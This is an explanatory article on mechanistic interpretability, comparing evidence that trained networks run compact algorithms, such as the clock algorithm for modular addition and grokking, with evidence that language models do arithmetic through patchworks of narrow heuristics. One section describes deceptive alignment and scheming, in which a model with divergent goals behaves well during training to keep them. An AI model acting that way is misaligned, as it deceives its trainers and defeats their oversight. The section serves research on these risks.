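# Compact algorithms found inside trained neural networks, and what they show against the heuristic-patchwork view

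## What counts as an algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, and nobody writes the procedure the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes.

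Researchers have found short, general procedures inside some trained networks. For example, certain small networks add numbers by rotating points around a circle. Researchers have also found networks that use large collections of narrow rules, each useful for a few inputs, with no single procedure behind them. They disagree about which of these training normally produces, and the answer affects how well anyone can predict a network's behaviour in situations its training didn't cover.

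### How a transformer computes

Most of the evidence concerns the transformer, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on the network keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. If h is the residual stream before a layer, the layer computes

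h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. For each position, the head takes the dot products of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices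 are the neurons.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that in a model with only attention heads, each logit is the projection of that sum onto one column of the unembedding matrix, so a researcher can split the logit into shares, one per head. Most models also normalise the vector between layers. For a fixed input, this is roughly equivalent to rescaling the shares, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

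A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. One of the best-known circuits continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A B, an attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer matches the current token to that information and raises the logit of C.

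### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A researcher might suspect that a model adds two-digit numbers the way schoolchildren do, and that its residual stream holds a carry, a signal that the units digits sum to ten or more.

The easiest test is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a quantity from the activations. If a linear probe can tell problems that need a carry from those that don't on new examples, the information is present in a form that later layers could easily use, but this doesn't show that they do use it. Success with a flexible, nonlinear probe is even weaker evidence, because the probe might compute the carry from the digits itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the two accuracies. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the carry is absent, because the network may hold it in a form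 that the probe cannot express.

Ablation means removing a component, or a direction in the activations, to see which behaviour gets worse. If w is the direction the probe found, the researcher replaces each activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which deletes whatever h contained along w. If the model now fails on sums with a carry but still solves the others, it needed that direction. However, a network often has redundant pathways, so an ablation without effect does not show that the component was unused, and an ablation with a large effect may have damaged something other than the carry. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison and checking behaviours that should stay intact.

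Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. The researcher might run the model on 58 + 16, which has a carry, and copy the suspected carry signal into a run on 32 + 41, which has none. If the model really carries, its answer should change from 73 to 83. Since 83 is the correct answer to neither problem, it would be hard to explain this change as a copied answer. Researchers usually measure the effect as the difference between the normal and patched runs in some score, such as the logit of the right answer. Patching can also test sufficiency: the researcher overwrites everything outside a proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

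Patching gives the strongest evidence of the three, but only for the inputs and replacement activations the researcher chose. It can also mislead when the hypothesis is too flexible. In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm the researcher proposes. They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a compact algorithm could account for the explained part while many special rules produce the rest.

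### Two ways to add

A compact algorithm is a single short procedure that covers a task's whole input domain. It counts only if researchers have found it in a network's weights and confirmed it by intervention. A patchwork of heuristics is a set of many narrow rules, each right for some inputs, whose combined contributions determine the answer. Transformers are well suited to combining rules this way because every component can add a little to the logits of several candidate answers, and the candidate with the largest total becomes the output.

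For example, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 addition problems with two numbers between 10 and 99. Carrying solves them with a table of one hundred one-digit sums and one further step: write down the last digit of the column's sum, and add one to the next column if the sum is ten or more.

A patchwork could solve the same problems with two families of rules. The first family uses last digits. For example, if the numbers end in 6 and 7, one rule votes for every answer that ends in 3. The second family uses rough size. If the first number is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 45 and 49, one rule votes for every answer from 80 to 88. For 36 + 47, only 83 gets both votes. Each size rule covers five values of each number and votes for nine consecutive answers, and at most one of those can have the right last digit. Together, 100 last-digit rules and 324 size rules therefore get all 8,100 problems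 right.

Suppose the training data contain no problem from the block 35–39 plus 65–69, and training never produces the size rule for it. On every training example, the patchwork still gives the same answer as carrying. It would score 99.7% on the full set of problems but fail on 36 + 67, where all answers ending in 3 are tied. Accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the two adders, but they differ in four measurable properties.

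| Property | Carrying | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the input domain | One procedure covers every problem | A last-digit rule covers 81 problems, a size rule 25 |
| Length of description | One hundred sums and a carry step, for numbers of any length | 424 rules for two-digit numbers, 32,500 for three-digit numbers |
| Reuse of parts | The same table and step serve every column of every problem | Each problem draws on two rules and leaves the others idle |
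| Unfamiliar inputs | Longer numbers need only more columns | No size rule applies to a missing block or to numbers above 99 |

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction when they explain the human mind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) separates the computational level, meaning the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, from the algorithmic level, meaning the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution. A system can behave as if it followed symbolic rules because those rules describe the problem correctly, even if its internal mechanism is quite different; a model might, for example, add correctly without carrying digits.

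### Degree and level of description

The distinction between the two adders is less sharp than the table suggests. Carrying also uses a small look-up table, and the 324 size rules can be summarized as "estimate the sum to within a window of nine." If a network computes that estimate with one set of components for all inputs, then estimating the sum and picking the number in the window with the right last digit is a fairly compact algorithm. If it has 324 separate detectors, the summary describes their joint effect and the mechanism is a patchwork. Ablation can distinguish these cases, because removing one detector spoils 25 problems, whereas damaging a shared estimate would spoil problems across the whole range.

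The computer scientist Thomas Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph of labelled operations and asks when a program implements it. His example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version subtracts the smaller number repeatedly, and another takes the remainder after division. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder, but the reverse does not hold. A single program therefore implements many algorithms at different levels of detail, so the question of which algorithm a network runs may have several correct answers.

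On this definition, the complete list of a network's matrices would also count as an algorithm, which would make the question trivial. Seiller therefore adds a condition of succinctness, which requires the algorithm's size to become a vanishing fraction of the program's size as programs grow. How quickly that fraction must shrink is a free choice, so compression is a matter of degree. He then uses a standard counting argument to show that the share of programs with any succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs grow, and suggests that one should not expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have one. This result may not carry over to trained networks, because the argument counts all programs equally and training does not pick weights at random. Only experiments can settle whether training favours the rare compressible settings.

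### Judging a mechanistic explanation

After running the tests, a researcher still has to judge whether the explanation based on them is good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define a valid mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false. Several explanations of one network may meet these criteria. They cite two published accounts of how the same model solves one algorithmic task, which both appeared valid but propose contradictory mechanisms. They draw on the philosophy of science to find grounds for choosing between explanations.

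Three of their criteria matter most. An explanation should be simple, as measured by the number of entities it posits, its description length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. It should hold on data that nobody had seen when the explanation was made. And it should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the balance between fit to the data and complexity. "The model carries digits, except in these forty cases" is easy to vary, since a forty-first exception adds little complexity.

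Simplicity is a virtue in a researcher's explanation, but it is easy to mistake for a finding about the network. Someone who looks for simple explanations will tend to report compact algorithms, even where a patchwork of heuristics produces much of the behaviour. The corrective is to measure completeness, which is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. Completeness is one of five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues would score mechanistic claims. The others are whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, whether findings survive a change of random seed or wording, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

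### Grokking and weight decay

Some networks appear to switch during training from memorizing cases to using a compact circuit. Grokking is a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples, long after accuracy on the training examples has become perfect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the network's complexity, as estimated by its description length or other proxies, typically falls at the same time, as one would expect if a compact circuit were replacing memorized cases. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock.

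Many grokking experiments use weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the size of the weights. In its common form, every training step shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps reducing errors. This favours solutions with small weights, which do not necessarily have short descriptions. However, a solution that reuses the same parts for every input may need less total weight than one with separate parts for separate cases.

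### Why the question matters for deceptive alignment

The dispute also entered debates about whether an AI system could deceive the people who train it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that works this way is called an internal optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Behaviour alone does not show that a system is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. In deceptive alignment, a model whose goals differ from the training objective behaves well in training in order to keep those goals. If trained networks are only bundles of heuristics, they seem less likely to develop a unified mechanism of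 search and objective, and so less likely to deceive in this way. Compact algorithms in trained networks would weaken that reassurance. However, a compact algorithm need not involve search, as carrying digits in addition shows, and goal-directedness may not require a unified mechanism. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) allows for "messy" goal-directedness, in which goals, beliefs and capabilities do not separate cleanly.

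There are three broad views of what training produces. The first is that networks tend towards compact algorithms when a task has a short solution and training lasts long enough. The second is that training typically produces a patchwork of heuristics, and that clean algorithms are exceptions found in small models and artificial tasks. The third, defended by Beckmann and Queloz, is that compact circuits and shallow heuristics coexist within a single model, so researchers need to find out which mechanism handles which task.

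## The case for compact algorithms from modular addition

The standard evidence that training can produce a compact algorithm comes from modular addition. In this task, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and totals wrap around at the modulus p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on the task and traced a procedure through the weights from input to output. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later revised this account in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They named the procedure the clock algorithm and found that similar networks often learn other methods, such as a "pizza" algorithm that adds two points on a circle as vectors. The original result is still the founding example for the view that training favours short, general procedures.

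### Addition as rotation

A clock adds modulo 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hour hand starts at 10 × 30° and turns another 3 × 30°. The same method works for any modulus p if the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, with x at the angle 2πx/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrap-around needs no separate rule because a full turn returns to the start.

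The numbers can also go around the circle in a different order. At frequency k, the number x sits at the angle w_k x, where w_k = 2πk/p, so counting up by one moves k places along the circle. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied use several frequencies at once, and the computation at each one has three steps.

1. The embedding table converts a and b into two points on the circle, at the angles α = w_k a and β = w_k b. Each point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle.

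2. The attention and MLP layers combine these coordinates into those of the point at the summed angle, α + β = w_k(a+b). They follow the angle-addition identities:

   cos(α+β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

   sin(α+β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute

   cos w_k(a+b−c) = cos w_k(a+b) · cos w_k c + sin w_k(a+b) · sin w_k c

   and add up the results for all frequencies. The total is the logit of c.

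The third step rotates the summed angle back by the angle of c and takes the cosine of the result to measure how close it is to zero. The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate (when p is prime, as in these experiments). This step is easy for a network because it needs only a weighted sum, with cos w_k c and sin w_k c as constants that the weights can store. The second step is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention is one way to do this, since a head multiplies its values by its attention weights and both can vary with the input.

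### A worked example with modulus 7

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cos w(a+b) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin w(a+b) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

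These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. A modulus of 7 has three distinct frequencies, since frequencies 4, 5 and 6 only repeat the first three in the opposite direction. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
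| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3. Those two score poorly at the other frequencies, where different wrong answers come closest. Summed over all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

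A perfectly precise network would need only one frequency, but the margin between the right answer and the nearest wrong one shrinks as the modulus grows. With modulus 113, the right answer scores 1 at any single frequency and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a slight error in the weights could change the outcome. Using several frequencies widens the margin, as Nanda and colleagues illustrate with frequencies from their network. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 places, one short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies but gets a negative score at a third, frequency 52. The network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, while the answers wrong by 8 and by 16 would score about 1.4 and 2.6.

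If a network used every available frequency, the formula would be exact. In the example, doubling each total, adding one and dividing by seven gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that such a formula represents the whole p × p addition table through shared waves, with no separate entry for each pair. The algorithm is compact in the sense used here because it uses the same few waves for every problem.

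### The trained network

Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113, which gives 12,769 ordered pairs of input numbers. They trained a network on 30% of the pairs, roughly 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each input had three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and the network gave its answer at the "=" token. The network was a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They used strong weight decay and trained for 40,000 epochs, each a full pass through the training pairs.

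The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks kept memorizing the training pairs and did not generalize.

To find the mechanism, the researchers applied a Fourier transform to the weights and activations. The transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Any list can be written this way, so finding waves is not evidence of an algorithm. The small number of frequencies the network uses is informative. Its embedding table has components of appreciable size at only six of the 56, and the later layers use five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

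The output end of the network fits the third step closely. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Projecting the neuron activations onto these directions gives the predicted functions cos w_k(a+b) and sin w_k(a+b), with 93–98% of the variance explained. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits across all pairs and candidates, more than 1.4 million numbers.

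The middle of the network matches the algorithm less neatly. Two attention heads multiply waves at frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two seem only to enlarge the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's output. This fit shows that the outputs have the form of the required products, but it does not explain, from the weights, how neurons that only set negative values to zero can multiply.

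### What the ablations add

A good fit can still miss part of the mechanism, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed components and measured the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. It was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the intact network, while guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give 4.7.

When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their fitted expressions, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Projecting the neuron activations onto the ten output directions and discarding the rest halved the loss. Deleting only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

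If an explanation covers 95% of the variance, the other 5% could still contain special rules of the kind the patchwork view proposes. If such rules had helped the network answer correctly, deleting that 5% should have raised the loss, but the loss fell. The drop matters little in practice because the intact network already assigned almost all the probability to the right answer.

The researchers repeated the analysis on four more networks with different random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from network to network. As before, removing those frequencies pushed the loss above the level of guessing, and removing everything else lowered it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this variation in frequencies to the starting weights. In two-layer networks without attention, each neuron settles on a single frequency determined by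 its random starting weights.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the share of pairs used in training. They conclude that every network that generalized with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The support for this broader claim is uneven. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. In three networks regularized with light dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay, they explained 71–74%. Fits at this level do not identify the algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the waves of the clock algorithm explain 81% of the variance in artificial data built from the pizza algorithm, and vice versa.

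Researchers have found similar structure in quite different networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) restricted most weight matrices to the values −1 and +1, or to −1, 0 and +1, hoping that training would find a simpler discrete method. The networks again relied on a few frequencies, though with more noise, and Li could not establish exactly which algorithm they used. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied an image generator that receives pictures of two letters, each standing for a number modulo 23, and draws the letter for the numbers' sum. In the simplest version, with one fixed picture per number, they found four main frequencies. The products from the angle-addition identities explained 87–96% of the variance in the relevant projections.

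### Three phases of training

The sudden rise in test accuracy suggests that the network discovers the algorithm all at once. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used their ablations to construct progress measures, which change gradually and indicate how much of the final mechanism is in place.

The first measure is restricted loss. At each stage of training, the researchers removed everything from the logits except a constant and the key-frequency terms of the finished algorithm, then measured the loss. This loss falls once the circuit can solve problems by itself. For the second measure, excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so the removal should barely affect a network that has only memorized but lead to much higher loss in one that depends on the circuit.

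| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, accuracy on the training pairs is already perfect and performance on unseen pairs barely moves, but the network is shifting from memorized answers to the circuit. The total size of its weights declines over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the shift. The circuit cannot yet determine the answers to unseen pairs because the memorized components still interfere with the logits. When the researchers kept only the five key frequencies, the partly trained network performed better than it did intact. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorized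 components and test accuracy jumps.

The four other seeds passed through the same phases. All five runs finished memorizing after about 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times. Testing several seeds matters because claims about grokking from a single seed can mislead, as *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows in a study of very small networks.

Barez and colleagues describe a practical limit of these measures. Researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they have to know the five final frequencies before they can track how those frequencies grow. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will occur.

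*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) concludes that, in networks without attention, grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. In these networks, the input weights resemble square waves, and each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, as angle addition requires. This pattern largely held even when incorrect training labels kept the network from generalizing. The researchers extracted the phases from one set of networks with 0.40% accuracy and built idealized networks around them, which reached 95.8%. However, the researchers also supplied some of the structure in the idealized networks, so the result shows that the phases held enough information to solve the task, but not that the original networks were computing with them.

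### What proponents infer

The modular addition results suggest that gradual training can build an algorithm whose steps are useful only together. Computing cos w_k(a+b), for instance, doesn't help unless the output matrices can use it. One might instead expect networks to accumulate parts that each help a little by themselves, forming a patchwork, because each training step only reduces the current error.

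Nanda and colleagues make this argument with the circuit that continues repeated sequences. They trained a two-layer transformer on random tokens that contained one repeated stretch. Outside the repetition, no token carried information about the next, so neither of the circuit's two heads was useful without the other. Training still produced both. Their preferred explanation is that random starting weights already contain faint versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. If this is right, networks can learn algorithms even when those algorithms need several coordinated parts.

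Proponents also have a reason to expect compact solutions to become more common with more data. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing becomes more complex as the number of training examples grows, while a general rule stays equally complex, so the rule eventually becomes the simpler solution. The argument assumes that a short rule exists and that training can find it.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. The highest, principled understanding, requires a model to stop relying on memorized facts and find a compact circuit that connects them. Grokking is their first indication that training can lead to such circuits. They argue that sceptics who think language models only match surface statistics will struggle to explain grokking.

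### A tiny task with a known answer

One objection is that modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs and one task to learn, and it trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Nanda and colleagues could test each intervention on every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. They also concede that one circuit solves their task, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for harder problems, and that the analysis took much manual work.

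The task also has an exact, short solution that the researchers could recognise. Mathematicians have long known that waves simplify addition on a cycle, so a Fourier transform was natural to try. For most of what a language model learns, researchers have no known solution to look for, so they might miss a compact algorithm or claim to find one where none exists.

Knowing the mathematics also allowed Nanda and colleagues to derive precise predictions that the ablations could have contradicted. The network learned the circular arrangement during training. They had not built trigonometry into it, and it received the numbers as arbitrary tokens, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

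The objection weakens the general claim more than the result itself. One well-understood case shows that training can produce a compact algorithm, but not how often it does, especially since researchers picked the task for its simple structure. Evidence from larger models is suggestive at best. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that others have observed similar Fourier features in large language models performing arithmetic. The clock algorithm uses such features, but a model could also use them as inputs to a large collection of narrow rules.

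## The case for patchworks of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that four general-purpose language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. Arithmetic is a good test of the patchwork view because it has a short, exact procedure that children learn at school. If training on ordinary text doesn't produce that procedure, there is less reason to expect compact algorithms for tasks with no known short solution.

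### Locating the arithmetic circuit

The four models were Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have 8 and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers did not train any of them further on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. On prompts with single-token answers, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right.

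To find the circuit, the researchers took 100 correctly answered prompts per operation and patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activation from a different prompt. For "226 − 68 =", with the answer r = 158, the other prompt might be "21 + 17 =", with the answer r′ = 38. If P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch, the effect of the component is

E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

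A patch that halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38 has an effect of 1.

Only a few attention heads matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, six are enough for subtraction, and three of these are used in all four operations. One of the three copies the first number to the "=" position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position, where a linear probe can read it only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

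The researchers next replaced the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average. The circuit retained 96% of the intact model's score, measured as the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. This measure is lenient, because a right answer with a logit of 19 still scores 0.95 when a wrong answer has 20. The circuit also included every MLP layer, so the result for individual neurons is more informative. Keeping about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer preserved most of the score.

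### How imprecise rules single out one answer

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and projected its output weights onto the vocabulary to see which answers it promotes. Many plots had recognisable shapes, showing that some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, and others when it leaves a given remainder on division by a fixed number or matches a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. A few respond when both numbers are equal, and in division some promote two to four unrelated results.

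The researchers then labelled neurons automatically. For a rule that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts to which a neuron contributes most, and gave the neuron that rule's label if the rule covered at least 60% of them. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons per operation, but the labels are only rough, because up to 40% of a neuron's top k prompts may fall outside the rule.

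For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. That leaves 31 candidates. Three remainder rules of the kind the researchers describe would be enough to pick out 158. In this simplified illustration, each rule adds one vote to the logit of every answer it fits:

| Candidate | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 173 | 188 |
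|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rule fits many wrong answers, but only 158 fits all four rules. The margin is just one vote, so a weak or missing rule can produce a tie or an error.

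A rule about the result has to work from the two original numbers, since the network hasn't computed the result yet. For example, 226 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 and 68 leaves remainder 3, so 226 − 68 leaves 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 5. The first MLP layer supplies some of the necessary information. One of its neurons responds to numbers ending in 8, and another responds to numbers above 100.

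### Knock-out tests and training checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons cause the right answers by setting all neurons of one heuristic type to zero. They compared 100 prompts that the heuristic covers with 100 that it does not, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on the others. The partial loss fits a patchwork in which several heuristics support each answer, but it also reflects that some neurons don't respond to every prompt their heuristic covers.

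In a second test, the researchers took a single prompt, listed the rules that should apply to it and removed the neurons that best fit those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular problem needs, which is the study's best evidence that they describe what the neurons do.

The explanation for the model's mistakes is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that, on average, more neurons applied to the failed problems, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly smaller. In any case, errors are not evidence against a single algorithm, since a network that runs one imprecisely would also make them.

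The researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training to find out whether the heuristics replace an earlier mechanism. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In the intermediate versions, those already in place accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to the score. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that a different mechanism produced the correct answers early on.

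This record shows no sudden switch of the kind seen in grokking, but even after full training, Pythia gets only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right. We therefore cannot learn from it whether better arithmetic comes from more heuristics or from a compact algorithm. The Llama models are much more accurate, but the researchers did not trace their training.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

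Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama models use different neurons for "5 + 3 =", a question about apples and a line of Python, as they might if their arithmetic were fragmented by context. They studied three models, with one, three and eight billion weights. For each format and operation, they ranked neurons by activation patching, then selected those in the top group for all three formats. In the largest model, 784 neurons met this test for addition.

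When the researchers set every late-layer neuron except the shared ones to its average activation, the model kept nearly all of its score on addition and subtraction. The score dropped rapidly when they set only the shared neurons to their averages, but changed little when they did the same to equally many random neurons. They left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so the result applies only to the last part of the computation.

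Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that such failures come from different states of one circuit. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Both runs use the same two numbers, and the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying them may simply put the answer into the failed run.

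The three formats clearly share a population of neurons, but the roles of those neurons are less stable than their identities. In the largest model, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats. That is well above the 1–5% expected by chance, and partial overlap was common, but it makes the individual rules look less like fixed units. Reuse of neurons across formats is one of the properties that distinguish a compact algorithm from a patchwork, although a single patchwork could also serve every format.

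### Many rules or one formula

A serious objection is that most of the evidence so far describes neurons one at a time, so what looks like a set of periodic rules may be a single algorithm. Suppose a network computing a − b has a rule for every remainder modulo n. The rule for remainder m is active when a − b has that remainder, and it raises the logit of every candidate answer c that has the same remainder. Together, the n rules raise the logit of c exactly when a − b − c is a multiple of n.

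The clock algorithm gets almost the same effect from a single wave. Adapted to subtraction, it adds cos(2π(a − b − c)/n) to the logit of c, and this term also peaks when a − b − c is a multiple of n. Range rules fit the same scheme. If many ranges overlap evenly, the number of ranges that contain both a − b and c is highest when the two are equal and falls as they move apart, so the rules' contributions add up to one broad peak. Together, the neurons would then compute a short sum of functions of a − b − c, even though each one looks like a separate rule.

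The types of rule researchers find make this reading plausible. In Naganna and colleagues' largest model, almost four fifths of the labels for the shared addition neurons on symbolic problems describe the result's digit pattern, remainder or range. A pattern in the last digit is a remainder modulo 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the addition neurons of a Llama model fall into groups by period, and other researchers describe the number representations in such models as helices.

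Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, because many other features and rules contribute to the answers. The gaps they found are also evidence against a single formula, under which rules of the same period should cover all remainders with similar strength. Their knock-out tests cannot show whether the neurons are separate rules or parts of one wave, because removing the neurons for remainder 3 modulo 5 should damage problems with that remainder in either case. A more decisive test would replace the neurons with the formula and measure accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues did in modular addition.

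How a model splits numbers into tokens may also matter. The models in these studies treat a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read single digits might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that networks trained from scratch on addition can use several strategies when the answer is a single token, and that their representations vary with the training method. When the answer spans several tokens, the networks have to compute sums modulo 1,000, which led them to circular representations.

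### Local rules on an Othello board

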